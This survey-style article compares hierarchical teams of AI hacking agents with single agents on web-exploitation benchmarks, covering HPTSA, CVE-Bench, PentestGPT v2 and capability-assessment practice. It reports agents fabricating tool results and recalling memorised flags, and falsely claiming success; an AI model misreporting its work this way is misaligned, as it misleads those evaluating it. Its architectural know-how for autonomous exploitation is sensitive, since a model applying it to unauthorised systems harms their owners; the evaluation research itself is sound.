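# Hierarchical teams of AI hacking agents and their use of security tools

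## What a hacking agent is made of and how it is tested

A hacking agent is a language model running in software that lets it attack computer systems without a person choosing each step. Security companies build such agents for penetration testing, in which the owner of a system authorises a simulated attack to find weak points before a hostile attacker does. AI developers and government institutes build them to learn what a new model would enable someone to do. Some designs run one model on its own, some have a planner that divides the work among specialised sub-agents, and many add the scanners and attack software that human testers use. A model's capability is hard to state because its score can vary widely between designs. For example, it may fail a hacking test alone but succeed in a team or with better tools.

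OpenAI's GPT-5 scored poorly in one set-up but turned out to be the best available model for another. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 could not solve any of the company's simulated networks unaided, even the easy ones. That same month, *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* (de Moor and Ziegler, 2025) described it as the strongest model XBOW had ever put into its automated penetration-testing platform, which the company sells. On XBOW's internal benchmark, the pass rate was 79% with GPT-5, against 55% with the previous best combination of models. The two accounts are compatible, because XBOW used different targets and compared GPT-5 with older models inside one platform. XBOW's figures therefore don't show how much the platform added to GPT-5.

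### The agent loop

All of these designs use the same loop. The model receives a prompt with the task, the available tools and some rules, and replies with an action, such as a command. The surrounding software runs the command and adds the output to the prompt. The model then replies to the longer prompt with its next action. Researchers often call this a ReAct loop, for "reasoning and acting".

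In *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026) built a very simple single agent with two tools, one to run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) and one to run Python programs. The agent had to give a reason for every action. It stopped when it printed the hidden string it was looking for, gave up, or reached 50 steps.

Each step of the loop adds text to the prompt, and a model can read only a limited amount at once, called its context window. The result of an early scan may matter dozens of steps later, but by then it may have dropped out of the window or be in the middle of a very long prompt, where models tend to overlook it. Much of what developers build around the loop is meant to deal with this.

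### What a scaffold adds

That surrounding software is called the scaffold, or often the "harness". *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines the term broadly enough to include a calculator that helps a model with arithmetic. Scaffolds for hacking tend to be larger, and may have a planner, sub-agents, memory, a set of tools and a check on results.

A planner keeps track of the whole attack and usually runs no tools itself. It decides what to try, assigns each task to a sub-agent, reads the sub-agent's report and drops any approach that isn't working. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys the published designs and finds two main arrangements. In ARACNE, the agents work in a fixed order. The planner writes a plan, another agent turns it into commands, and a summariser condenses the output for the planner. PTFusion's master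 agent instead chooses as it goes between a sub-agent for reconnaissance (finding out which machines and services exist) and one for attack. Some planners store the plan as a list of steps, while others use a tree with the target at the root and a branch for each approach, so that after a failure the system can return to the last fork.

The main argument for dividing the work is that each sub-agent's context window holds only what its own part requires. The argument against is that agents lose information whenever they hand work over, and a planner's wrong assumption misdirects every agent below it. A single agent has no handovers, but it must plan, get the syntax of each command right and interpret long outputs, all in one context window.

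Papers also differ in what they count as a separate agent. The PentestGPT-v2 paper calls its system single-agent although it has a separate summariser, while the ARACNE paper counts the summariser as an agent. Peng and colleagues count any model that has its own role, context window and authority to make decisions. Readers comparing "single-agent" and "multi-agent" results across papers should probably check the system diagrams before relying on those labels.

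Memory covers whatever the scaffold does to keep old findings usable. AutoPentest uses the crude method of cutting text, keeping only the first and last 3,000 characters of any output longer than 30,000. Other scaffolds have a model summarise the older steps, or instruct the agent to write passwords and weaknesses into a notes file as soon as it finds them. Compression can hurt performance. In experiments with EnIGMA, an agent for security puzzles, an overly simple summariser lowered the success rate by 2.6%.

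An agent's tools determine what actions it can take. With a shell and a Python interpreter, the model can write whatever program it lacks, but specialised tools save it the work. A scanner probes a machine or website and lists what it finds, such as open ports, software versions and known weak points. A fuzzer feeds a program large numbers of generated inputs to make it fail, since a crash often indicates a flaw that an attacker could use. An exploitation framework is a package of ready-made attack modules, and the best known is Metasploit. A tool-protocol server offers any of these tools to any model through a common interface, such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, so developers don't have to rewrite the connection for each model.

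Most security tools were made for people, and a model with access to one may not be able to use it. De Moor and Ziegler found that browsers and the web-testing program Burp Suite were hard for a language model to operate, so XBOW wrote replacements with simpler inputs and outputs.

A check can come before or after an action. In one of the designs that Bouchari and colleagues built, an evaluator scores the reason for each action before it runs and sends weak ones back with comments. XBOW's validators test each finished attack before the system reports it, but with GPT-5 they passed some invalid cross-site scripting attacks, in which an attacker plants code in a web page. Some check seems necessary, because eight of the 13 open-source frameworks that Peng and colleagues ran reported success at least once after mistaking another string for the answer, such as encoded text that resembled it.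 Stronger models did not eliminate the problem. A tester with an answer key will catch such an error, but a real target has no key, and the agent stops too early.

### Structure, tools and computation

A new scaffold usually changes several things at once, so a higher score has several possible causes. Three of these are useful to distinguish, namely structure, tools and computation. Structure is how the work is divided, such as whether there is one agent or a planner with sub-agents, and which agents report to which. Tools are the actions available. Computation is the number of attempts the system gets and its token budget, which is how much text it may read and write in one attempt (a token is a word or a fragment of one).

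PTFusion assigns reconnaissance and attack to different sub-agents and puts the tools for each on a separate tool-protocol server. Comparing it with a plain agent in a shell would therefore vary both structure and tools, making their effects hard to separate. XBOW's platform also has purpose-built tools and a team of specialists under a coordinator, and it adds a third difference by making repeated passes over each target.

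Bouchari and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of an agent's structure. They compared their single agent with a version that added an evaluator and another that added both an evaluator and a planner. All three had the same two tools, general instructions and limit of 50 steps. But the step count left out the evaluator's calls to the model, so the versions could still use different amounts of computation.

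The omission could matter because more computation can improve results by itself. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, ran some of its hacking tasks with unusually large token budgets. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. A team that used five times as many tokens as a single agent might therefore gain that much without any help from its structure. However, the effects of computation and scaffold can never be separated perfectly. AISI had to add a tool to the scaffold that condensed the models' history so they could use 50 million tokens, and it could not say precisely how much of the gain came from the scaffold rather than the models.

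### Kinds of test

Testers also choose how much to tell the agent. In security, a zero-day vulnerability usually means a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about and so has had zero days to fix. Studies of agents use the term more loosely. In their zero-day setting, researchers don't tell the agent which flaw the target has, though the flaw may already be public. In the one-day setting, they give the agent a description of the flaw, often from CVE, the public catalogue of known flaws. This resembles an attacker who reads a security notice and attacks machines whose owners haven't yet installed the fix. The description removes most of the search, which can be a large part of the work. HPTSA, the 2024 system in which a planner with specialist sub-agents beat a single agent, was tested in the harder zero-day setting.

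The most common test format is the capture-the-flag challenge, a self-contained puzzle in which the tester hides a string, the flag, where only a successful attack should reach it. The tester scores an attempt by comparing the string the agent submits with the flag. XBOW commissioned 104 web application challenges of this kind, and several later studies use challenges from this set. Bouchari and colleagues used 30 of them and gave their agents only the target's address. These challenges are cheap to run and repeatable, but a typical one runs a single service, and Peng and colleagues argue that success on them doesn't show whether an agent can plan an attack across a network.

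A cyber range is meant to test that. It is a simulated network of several machines which the agent must attack in many linked steps, so that a password from one machine may open the next. One of the two ranges in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, called "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network and takes 32 steps. AISI counts completed steps as well as full solutions, which distinguishes an agent that fails at the thirtieth step from one that fails at the second. Its ranges are still easier than most real networks because they are small and undefended, and the agent starts with a foothold inside. Other tests fall between the puzzle and the range. They cover either one complete machine or a single stage of an attack, such as gaining administrator rights on a computer where the agent already has an ordinary account.

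Any public test can leak into a model's training data. EnIGMA's developers ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet on an older set of challenges, and in 38.4% of runs the model wrote out a series of actions and invented their results in a single reply, without touching the target. Sometimes the reply included the flag, apparently from memory. Testers respond by commissioning new challenges, choosing recent flaws or disguising software names, but these measures mostly delay the problem.

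### Counting repeated attempts

Language models choose their words partly at random, so an agent may fail a task once and solve it the next time. Many studies therefore report pass@k, the share of tasks that the agent solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose that every attempt succeeds with the same probability p and that attempts are independent. All k attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and

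pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.5 and k = 3, this gives 1 − 0.125, or 87.5%.

Real results usually fall short of the formula. The single agent that Bouchari and colleagues ran on GPT-5 made three attempts at each of 30 challenges and succeeded in 45 of the 90 runs, so p = 0.5 overall. The formula predicts that it would solve about 26 challenges at least once, but it solved 19, or 63%, because the challenges were not equally hard. It solved 12 of them every time, seven once or twice, and 11 never. When difficulty varies, the formula has to be applied to each task separately and the results averaged. This always gives a lower figure than applying the formula to the pooled success rate, because extra attempts do not help on tasks that the agent solves every time or cannot solve at all.

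A larger k also allows more computation, since an agent with three attempts may use three times the tokens of an agent with one. Comparing a single agent's pass@1 with a team's pass@3 therefore does not isolate the effect of the team's structure. The choice of k also affects how realistically the test models an attacker. Three attempts without penalty are realistic against a target that nobody watches, but less so where the first failure sets off an alarm.

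### Capability assessments and elicitation

A capability assessment tests what harm a model could enable, and developers use the result to decide on release and safeguards. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* defines the "High" level for hacking as covering models that can either develop working zero-day remote attacks on well-defended systems or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. If a model stays below such a level only because the assessors' scaffold was poor, the assessment has failed, since an attacker may write a better scaffold.

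Assessors therefore try to draw out a model's best performance, a process called elicitation. The techniques in AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* include improving prompts, giving the model tools, choosing among several candidate answers, and having several copies of a model criticise one another. One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), also counts multi-agent set-ups as elicitation and ties the amount of effort to the resources of the attackers it covers.

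METR (2024), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, proposed a rule for handling failures that is directly relevant to the GPT-5 puzzle. Under this rule, assessors should repair spurious failures or count the run as a success. A failure is spurious if, for example, a bug cuts off the instructions or the agent submits an unchecked answer with most of its budget unspent. Real failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, still count as failures once the assessors have made an honest attempt to fix them on practice tasks. METR offered the rule as informed guesswork, and the two kinds of failure can be hard to tell apart. If the rule is roughly right, the higher of two scores is the better guide to capability, provided that the likely attackers could assemble the same set-up. The lower score is still useful for working out what the set-up contributed.

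Even the higher score is only a lower bound, which is how OpenAI's own framework treats any single round of elicitation. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the point of elicitation is to find an upper bound. The two bounds could be far apart. AISI gives the hypothetical case of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million, enough to move it across a risk threshold without any change to the model.

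## The 2024 experiments in which a team beat a single agent

In April 2024, a research group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign showed that a single agent could attack real software if it was told what the flaw was. Two months later, the group reported that a team of agents could often do this without being told. The second result is the best-known evidence for teams of hacking agents, but it comes from tests on only 14 targets.

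### A single agent that needed a description

Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, collected 15 known flaws and set up the vulnerable software in a sandbox. Their agent, a 91-line program, ran GPT-4 in the plain loop with a browser, a terminal, web search, a file editor and a code interpreter. Given the CVE description, the agent exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87%) at least once in five attempts, and 40% of its attempts succeeded. GPT-3.5 and eight open models exploited none in the same scaffold.

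Without the CVE descriptions, GPT-4 exploited one flaw out of 15, or 7%. Fang and colleagues concluded that finding a flaw is harder than exploiting it, but their figures are somewhat mixed. Over five attempts, the agent identified the right flaw on five of the 15 targets but exploited only one of them. Roughly identifying the other four flaws wasn't enough to exploit them, so a CVE description presumably helps with the attack as well as the search. The agent also didn't work longer to make up for the missing information, averaging about 21 actions per run without a description and 24 with one.

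The run records showed that, without a description, the agent would list several possible kinds of attack, choose one and try variations on it, but would not go back and try another. This seemed to be one reason for the failures. Fang and colleagues suspected that the limited context window was partly responsible for this behaviour. They suggested that a planner and sub-agents might help, and built such a system next.

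### How HPTSA divides the work

HPTSA stands for "hierarchical planning and task-specific agents". Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) presented the first version in *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*. The group later changed the tools, targets and results, and Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2026) published the revised paper under the same title. Its figures supersede the original ones.

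The system has three levels. At the top, a planner explores the website and decides which pages look promising and what to try on them. Below it, a team manager chooses which specialist from the third level to send. The manager also keeps the specialists' reports, so it can send a specialist back with more detailed instructions or use what one has learned to direct another.

At the bottom are six expert agents. Four of them each cover one kind of web flaw:

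- cross-site scripting
- SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a website's input
- cross-site request forgery, in which a logged-in user's browser sends a request that the user didn't intend
- server-side template injection, in which the server runs an attacker's text as part of a page template

The fifth operates ZAP, an open-source web scanner, and the sixth is a general web hacker. All six have a browser, a terminal and file tools. Besides ZAP, the only dedicated tool is sqlmap, which lets the SQL injection agent automate its tests. The researchers also gave the experts their own prompts and documents, mostly tutorials and papers on the relevant kind of flaw.

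Zhu and colleagues expected HPTSA to work better than a single agent because web pages quickly fill one agent's context window, and because the one-day agent had trouble backtracking. In HPTSA, the agents above the SQL injection agent decide whether SQL injection was the wrong idea, so it doesn't have to make that decision itself.

In one recorded attempt, for example, the team attacked a content-management system with two flaws from the test set. The manager sent the cross-site scripting agent three times. On its first run it logged in and stopped with a list of ideas, on the second it exploited a scripting flaw that wasn't the one in the catalogue, and on the third it exploited the right one. Three runs by the SQL injection agent then failed, but their reports pointed to the administration pages, so the manager sent the request-forgery agent there with narrower instructions. That agent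 exploited the second flaw on the first of its three runs. A single "attempt" by the team can therefore include nine specialist runs, which matters when comparing the team with a single agent (see "How much of a team's advantage is extra computation").

### The test and its results

The 14 targets were open-source web applications with flaws published between February and May 2024. The GPT-4 version tested was trained on data up to December 2023, so it could not have memorised them. Zhu and colleagues included only flaws that they could exploit by hand, and they read the agents' traces to confirm each success. This was a zero-day test only in the loose sense, since the flaws were new to the model but already public. Models have since passed the stricter version, with flaws that were not yet known. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*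 that the model found and exploited several such flaws in real software where none had been planted.

Using GPT-4, HPTSA exploited 42% of the targets within five attempts (pass@5), and 18% of its individual attempts succeeded (pass@1). The team scored 4.3 times as high on pass@1 and 2.0 times as high on pass@5 as a single agent, the one-day agent without its vulnerability descriptions. With the descriptions, the one-day agent outperformed the team, scoring up to 1.8 times as high on pass@5. The two conventional tools, ZAP and Metasploit, scored 0%.

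MetaGPT, a general-purpose multi-agent system, also scored 0%, so having several agents was evidently not enough. However, MetaGPT wasn't designed for hacking, and its failure may have little to do with how it divides work.

Many accounts of HPTSA give a pass@5 of 53%, which comes from the first version of the paper. In that version, Fang and colleagues also reported a pass@1 of 33.3%. The team scored 4.5 times as high as the single agent on pass@1 and 2.7 times as high on pass@5. They reported 15 flaws, but their table lists 14. The revision replaced two of the listed flaws and added sqlmap, which had been unusable at first because OpenAI's agent service cut off any tool after ten minutes. The team's pass@5 fell even though it had gained a tool, possibly because the targets had changed. The pass@5 scores correspond to eight successes out of 15 in the first version and six out of 14 in the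 second, and the ratios imply three successes for the single agent both times.

### What the numbers can support

The revised paper gives percentages and ratios, from which approximate counts can be inferred. Five attempts at each of 14 targets make 70 runs. If the team succeeded in 13 runs across six targets and the single agent in three runs across three targets, the ratios are 13/3 = 4.3 for runs and 6/3 = 2.0 for targets, as reported. The percentages also fit if the researchers dropped the decimals instead of rounding, since 13/70 is 18.6% and 6/14 is 42.9%. The table lists the inferred counts, including those for the paper's three ablations (tests in which the researchers removed one part of the system) and for a run with a newer model.

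| System (on GPT-4 unless stated) | Successful runs out of 70 | Targets exploited out of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Full team | 13 | 6 |
| Single agent, no description | 3 | 3 |
| Team with a generic agent in place of the specialists | about 6 | 3 |
| Team without documents | about 6 | about 5 |
| Specialists chosen at random, no hierarchy | 1 | 1 |
| Full team on o3 | 11 | 5 |

The team's advantage over the single agent depends heavily on the metric. The single agent's implied pass@5 is about 21%, which is higher than the team's pass@1 of 18%, so running the single agent five times would have reached about as many targets as running the team once. However, the five runs would probably have cost about four times as much, since Zhu and colleagues put a team run at $4.39 and a run of the one-day agent in the earlier experiment at $3.52.

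The team and the single agent differ by three targets on pass@5. The most favourable case for the team in a paired comparison is that it exploited every target the single agent did, plus three more. Even then, if the two systems were equally good, all three differences would favour the team one time in eight, so the result isn't strong evidence that the team is better. The gap in successful runs, 13 to three, is less convincing than it looks because five runs against the same website are not independent tests.

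The team's successes were concentrated on six of the 14 targets. It succeeded in roughly 13 of 30 runs on those six and failed all 40 runs on the other eight. If every attempt had an independent 18% chance of success, five attempts per target would succeed at least once on 1 − 0.82^5 = 63% of targets, or about nine. More attempts might not have helped. On two of the eight failed targets, the flaw was behind an address that was difficult or impossible to find by browsing the site.

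The single agent's three successes, by contrast, seem to have been on three different targets. The team may therefore have improved reliability on the targets it could hack about as much as it increased their number.

### What each part of the team contributed

In the first ablation, Zhu and colleagues replaced the specialists with one generic hacking agent. Pass@1 fell by a factor of 2.1 and pass@5 by half. This version reached about three targets, no more than the single agent had, so without specialists to direct, the planner and manager added little to the number of targets reached.

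Removing the documents also cut pass@1 by a factor of 2.1, but pass@5 fell by only 20%, which is about one target if the figure is relative to the full team's score. The documents apparently made the team more consistent without much changing how many targets it could hack within five attempts.

Performance fell most when the researchers removed the hierarchy and called the specialists at random. Pass@1 fell by a factor of 13 and pass@5 by a factor of six, which leaves a single success in 70 runs. This was worse than the single agent, probably because most of the specialists spent their runs looking for a kind of flaw that the site didn't have.

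These results support the claim that HPTSA needed both its hierarchy and its specialists. They don't isolate the effect of structure, because none of the ablations gave the single agent the specialists' documents and tools. The published description of the one-day agent mentions no documents, ZAP or sqlmap, so the main comparison changed the structure, tools and documents together. A single agent with the same documents and tools might have closed some of the gap. The prompts may also have differed. Zhu and colleagues customised the team's prompts for each flaw, for example to supply a user account, and it is unclear how closely the single agent's prompts matched them.

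The team also depended heavily on its backbone model. It exploited nothing when it ran on two open models, Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen 2.5 72B, which often repeated the same mistaken approach. Llama also refused 31% of requests. OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 did no better than GPT-4, scoring 16% on pass@1 and 36% on pass@5. In 30% of its attempts, o3 copied commands straight from the documents without adapting them to the site. Documents that had helped GPT-4 were causing errors, which suggests that a scaffold built around one model can limit a later one. Zhu and colleagues did not run o3 as a single agent, so it is unknown whether o3 needed the team. Later studies made that comparison with other models (see "Teams against single agents with newer models").

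### CVE-Bench

The same group then built a larger test, *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025), from 40 web flaws, all rated critical and published between May and mid-June 2024. Each could take a person between 5 and 24 hours to set up and exploit. An automatic grader replaced the manual reading of traces. It checks for eight outcomes, such as an administrator login or the theft of a secret database table, and accepts any one of them, so an agent can succeed through a flaw other than the one in the catalogue.

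Zhu and colleagues ran three agents on GPT-4o, with a limit of 30 iterations and five repetitions per task. T-Agent was a team derived from HPTSA, and its SQL injection group had sqlmap. Cy-Agent was a single agent, the default in Cybench, an earlier benchmark of security puzzles. AutoGPT was a general-purpose agent that summarises what it has seen, criticises its own reasoning and then plans the next step.

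The paper gives two incompatible accounts of the scores. In the introduction, the team reaches 13% in the one-day setting with five attempts, against 2.5% for Cy-Agent. In the results section, the best scores are 13% in the zero-day setting and 25% in the one-day setting, and AutoGPT has the highest pass@5. Cy-Agent is well behind the team in both accounts. But if the results section is right, AutoGPT, a general agent with no assigned specialists, did at least as well as the team, and the team's lead depended a lot on its being compared with Cy-Agent. Zhu and colleagues thought Cy-Agent's design suited puzzles with a clear target better than sites it had to explore.

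Stealing database contents made up 68% of the team's successful zero-day attacks and none of AutoGPT's. The researchers attributed this to the tool sqlmap. In one case, after sqlmap had confirmed a weak point, the supervising agent told the SQL group to attack it by hand. The group failed 12 times before it went back to sqlmap and succeeded. The team was also expensive to run, reading about 627,000 tokens per zero-day task, compared with 142,000 for Cy-Agent and 284,000 for AutoGPT.

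*CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026), from a separate group at Fudan University, repeated the comparison between the team and Cy-Agent. It used version 2.1 of the benchmark and four newer models, with four attempts per task. In the zero-day setting, the team scored between 17.5% and 35%, and Cy-Agent between 15% and 22.5%. The team beat Cy-Agent with every model in both settings, by one to five tasks out of 40. This consistency is some evidence that the team is better, since the researchers have no stake in HPTSA.

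But the budgets were unequal, because Cy-Agent was limited to 30 steps while the team kept its default settings. The choice of single agent mattered here too. Fan and colleagues also ran a minimal agent that could do little more than issue shell commands. In the one-day setting, its estimated pass@4 was higher than the team's with two of the four models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B. In the zero-day setting, where the agent has to search for the flaw, the team scored higher with all four.

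Scores on CVE-Bench have since risen far above these. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026) reports 90% for that model and 87% for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. Both figures are pass@1, averaged over three runs, in the zero-day setting and without access to the applications' source code. OpenAI used version 1.0 of the benchmark and ran only 34 of the 40 tasks, so the scores aren't directly comparable with those from Fudan. Still, the difference between backbone models now looks much larger than any difference between a team and a single agent on these tasks. OpenAI's security experts consider the flaws relatively straightforward, and a score of 90% on a single attempt leaves little room for a team to show an advantage.

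## Teams against single agents with newer models

HPTSA outperformed a single agent in tests with GPT-4, which tended to keep trying variations on one idea instead of going back for another. If teams mainly compensate for weaknesses like this, their advantage should shrink as models improve. Four groups of researchers published evidence on this in 2026, mostly from challenges with a single target, and their results only partly support the prediction. Good single agents solved about as many challenges as most teams on the same model, although in one experiment extra structure made success more reliable. But even with newer models, scores varied a lot between scaffolds.

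### The convergence argument

*What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the best of three trials for five existing hacking systems on the 104 XBOW challenges. AutoPT was a single agent, while PentestAgent, VulnBot and Cochise were teams. The fifth system, PentestGPT, began as an assistant for human testers. With GPT-4o, the five systems solved between 27% and 39% of the challenges. With GPT-5, they all improved, solving between 40% and 49%.

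Deng and colleagues concluded that the older designs mostly compensated for temporary weaknesses in the models. Separate agents for reconnaissance and attack helped models that were poor at following long instructions, and summaries helped models with small context windows. Newer models need both less. Other difficulties, such as planning across ten or more steps or judging when to abandon an approach, come from the task itself and should outlast any one generation of models. On this view, a scaffold stays useful only if it addresses these lasting difficulties.

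How much the systems converged depends on the measure. The best score was 44% higher than the worst with GPT-4o and 22.5% higher with GPT-5, but the absolute gap fell only from 12 to 9 percentage points. A relative gap tends to shrink when all the scores rise, even if the best system keeps nearly the same lead in challenges solved. The gap in failures barely changed, as the best system failed 16% fewer challenges than the worst with GPT-4o and 15% fewer with GPT-5.

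Deng and colleagues later ran four of the five systems, leaving out Cochise, on three newer models. The gaps did not shrink any further.

| Backbone model | Lowest score | Highest score | Gap in points | Relative gap | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27% | 39% | 12 | 44% | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 40% | 49% | 9 | 23% | 15% |
| GPT-5.2, extended reasoning | 50% | 61% | 11 | 22% | 22% |
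| Claude Opus 4.5, extended reasoning | 51% | 60% | 9 | 18% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, extended reasoning | 45% | 54% | 9 | 20% | 16% |

With GPT-5 and every newer model, the single agent AutoPT had the lowest score and the team PentestAgent had the highest. PentestAgent's lead over AutoPT grew from 6 points with GPT-4o to between 9 and 11 with the newer models, while VulnBot's lead over AutoPT shrank from 11 points to between 5 and 7. Neither trend isolates the effect of teamwork, because the systems also had different tools and PentestAgent could look up security documents.

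A second test, on 13 complete machines, is similarly ambiguous. Deng and colleagues report that the range of machines compromised narrowed from 4–6 with GPT-4o to 7–8 with GPT-5. The second range omits Cochise, which compromised four machines with either model. With Cochise included, the gap between best and worst grew from two machines to four. Omitting it can be justified because its developers designed it for corporate Windows networks, but its result shows that a better model doesn't necessarily improve a specialised scaffold's performance.

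The same researchers built PentestGPT v2 to deal with the lasting difficulties, and by their own count it is a single agent. It stores possible attacks in a tree and gives each branch a difficulty score:

D = 0.3H + 0.3(1 − E) + 0.2C + 0.2(1 − S).

H is the estimated number of steps remaining, scaled from 0 to 1 across the active branches. E is the strength of the evidence that the branch will work, C is the share of the context window already in use, and S is the success rate of earlier actions on the branch. The system gathers more information when the score is above 0.6 and attacks when it is below 0.3. Between those values, the model decides. If the score is still above 0.8 after three attempts, the system drops the branch.

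With GPT-5.2 and extended reasoning, PentestGPT v2 solved 85% of the XBOW challenges, compared with 61% for the best older system. In the ablation, a plain agent with a shell solved 54%, in the middle of the four older systems. Better tools raised this to 68% (see "Experiments that add or remove security tools"), adding tree search raised it to 77%, and adding a memory outside the context window raised it to 85%. Planning and memory therefore added 17 points on a fairly strong model, without a team. The lead over the older systems may be somewhat inflated, because Deng and colleagues tested their own design against systems run with default settings, but the ablation doesn't depend on those systems.

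PentestGPT v2's difficulty score can't separate a hopeless path from one that needs a new idea. The system failed on only one of the 13 machines, where it had to attack a custom protocol with no public documentation. It dropped the relevant branch after three failures, as designed.

Short challenges may also understate what teams can do. According to *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026), single agents with tools do well on short engagements but get worse as the work goes on and their context fills up. Deng and colleagues say a typical XBOW challenge takes one to three steps, which gives this problem little time to develop. The section "Research tests on whole networks" covers tests that require longer attacks.

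### Thirteen frameworks on one model

Peng and colleagues ran the largest comparison on a single backbone model, testing 13 open-source frameworks on DeepSeek-Chat-v3.2. Each framework had two attempts at each of 22 of the XBOW challenges. Each success earned 2 points on an easy challenge, 3 on a medium one and 5 on a hard one, for a maximum total of 130.

The two added baselines were Anthropic's Claude Code and Kimi CLI. Both are coding agents, which are general-purpose commercial programs that write and run code for software developers. They also ran on DeepSeek, with a simple prompt and a terminal in Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with common security tools.

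| System | Single agent? | Easy (of 36) | Medium (of 54) | Hard (of 40) | Total (of 130) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTFSOLVER | No | 36 | 42 | 10 | 88 |
| LuaN1ao | No | 26 | 42 | 15 | 83 |
| XBow-Competition | Yes | 34 | 33 | 10 | 77 |
| SickHackShark | No | 28 | 39 | 10 | 77 |
| Kimi CLI (baseline) | Yes | 34 | 33 | 5 | 72 |
| Claude Code (baseline) | Yes | 28 | 36 | 5 | 69 |
| Tinyctfer | Yes | 34 | 24 | 10 | 68 |
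| CyberStrike | Yes | 28 | 27 | 0 | 55 |
| newmapta | No | 30 | 24 | 0 | 54 |
| H-Pentest | No | 24 | 24 | 0 | 48 |
| Cruiser | No | 18 | 24 | 0 | 42 |
| CHYing | No | 22 | 18 | 0 | 40 |
| sub-agent-autopt | No | 18 | 9 | 5 | 32 |
| VulnBot | No | 18 | 9 | 0 | 27 |
| PentestGPT | No | 18 | 0 | 0 | 18 |

The three frameworks that Peng and colleagues classed as single agents all finished in the top six of the 13. They averaged 67 points, against 51 for the other ten. But those ten ranged from 18 to 88, so whether a system is a team is a poor predictor of its score. On medium challenges, the best teams (CTFSOLVER, LuaN1ao and SickHackShark) scored 39 to 42, while the three single agents scored 24 to 33. Peng and colleagues' summary that single agents are "not inferior" on most easy and medium tasks therefore slightly overstates the single agents' performance.

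The 13 frameworks succeeded in 12 of their 104 attempts at hard challenges. LuaN1ao had the best result, with three successes in eight attempts. Four other frameworks, including two of the single agents, had two successes each. This difference is too small to show that teams are better at hard tasks.

Peng and colleagues reviewed the logs by hand to explain the ranking. In a single agent, the model that interprets a result also chooses the next action and has access to the earlier history. This suits puzzles that require many quick adjustments. Several of the weaker teams lost information in handovers or divided the work badly. H-Pentest had three planners, whose suggestions sometimes conflicted. In sub-agent-autopt, the executor's reports included too little about why a task had failed, so the planner often assigned nearly the same task again.

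The two best teams avoided these problems in different ways. LuaN1ao's agents depended less on messages because they shared two structured records, one of tasks and one of findings and how they were connected. In CTFSOLVER, one agent explored the site and suggested lines of attack, then several identical agents tried them in parallel, hardly communicating, until one succeeded. Peng and colleagues point out that the parallel stage is closer to several single agents working independently than to a team, so the top score is weak evidence for close collaboration.

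They also ran CTFSOLVER and the single agent XBow-Competition on four other models.

| Backbone model | CTFSOLVER | XBow-Competition | Team's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat-v3.2 | 88 | 77 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner-v3.2 | 91 | 68 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 | 74 | 55 | 19 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 84 | 94 | −10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 106 | 99 | 7 |

The team's lead was smallest, or negative, with the two models that did best in the single agent. This is consistent with the convergence argument, but from the logs, part of each gap also appears to reflect how well a model's habits fitted the program's rules. XBow-Competition treats any reply without an action as the end of the task, and GPT-5.2 sometimes stopped acting and began to summarise after about 20 of its 100 rounds. CTFSOLVER limits each of its parallel agents to 30 rounds, and Gemini often ran out of rounds when it was close to a solution.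 With Opus 4.6, the strongest model in the test, the team still succeeded five times on hard challenges, compared with three times for the single agent.

### Reliability and coverage

Extra structure can make a system more reliable without increasing the number of challenges it can solve. Bouchari and colleagues tested three designs on GPT-5, and each solved 19 of 30 challenges at least once in three attempts. The single agent succeeded in 45 of 90 runs. Adding an evaluator raised this to 50, and adding a planner as well raised it to 53. The full design solved 16 challenges on every attempt, compared with 12 for the single agent. On the 19 challenges that each design could solve, the success rate per run was 79% for the single agent and 93% for the full design.

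The full design was also cheaper than the single agent, averaging $0.59 per challenge instead of $0.90, because it took fewer steps. In HPTSA, by contrast, a team run cost more than a single-agent run. But the full design took nearly three times as long per run as the single agent, about 15 minutes instead of under six.

The single agent tended to wander. In one run it found a usable weakness at step nine but then tried several unrelated addresses and did not recover the flag until step 22. With a plan, the agent wandered less and gave up sooner when the plan was wrong. The gain was modest, at eight extra successes in 90 runs, but the intermediate design fell between the other two, as expected if the effect is real.

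The limit of 19 came mostly from problems that a planner could not solve. The planner failed to identify the flaw in seven challenges, as did every other system tested. In four more, it identified the flaw but the agents could not exploit it. Those four included all three cross-site scripting challenges, which required a browser that the agents didn't have.

The experiment can't show whether structure matters less with a better model, because Bouchari and colleagues did not test GPT-4.1 with a planner or an evaluator. As a single agent, GPT-4.1 solved nine of the 30 challenges. Switching to GPT-5 more than doubled the number solved, but it stayed the same when the structure changed.

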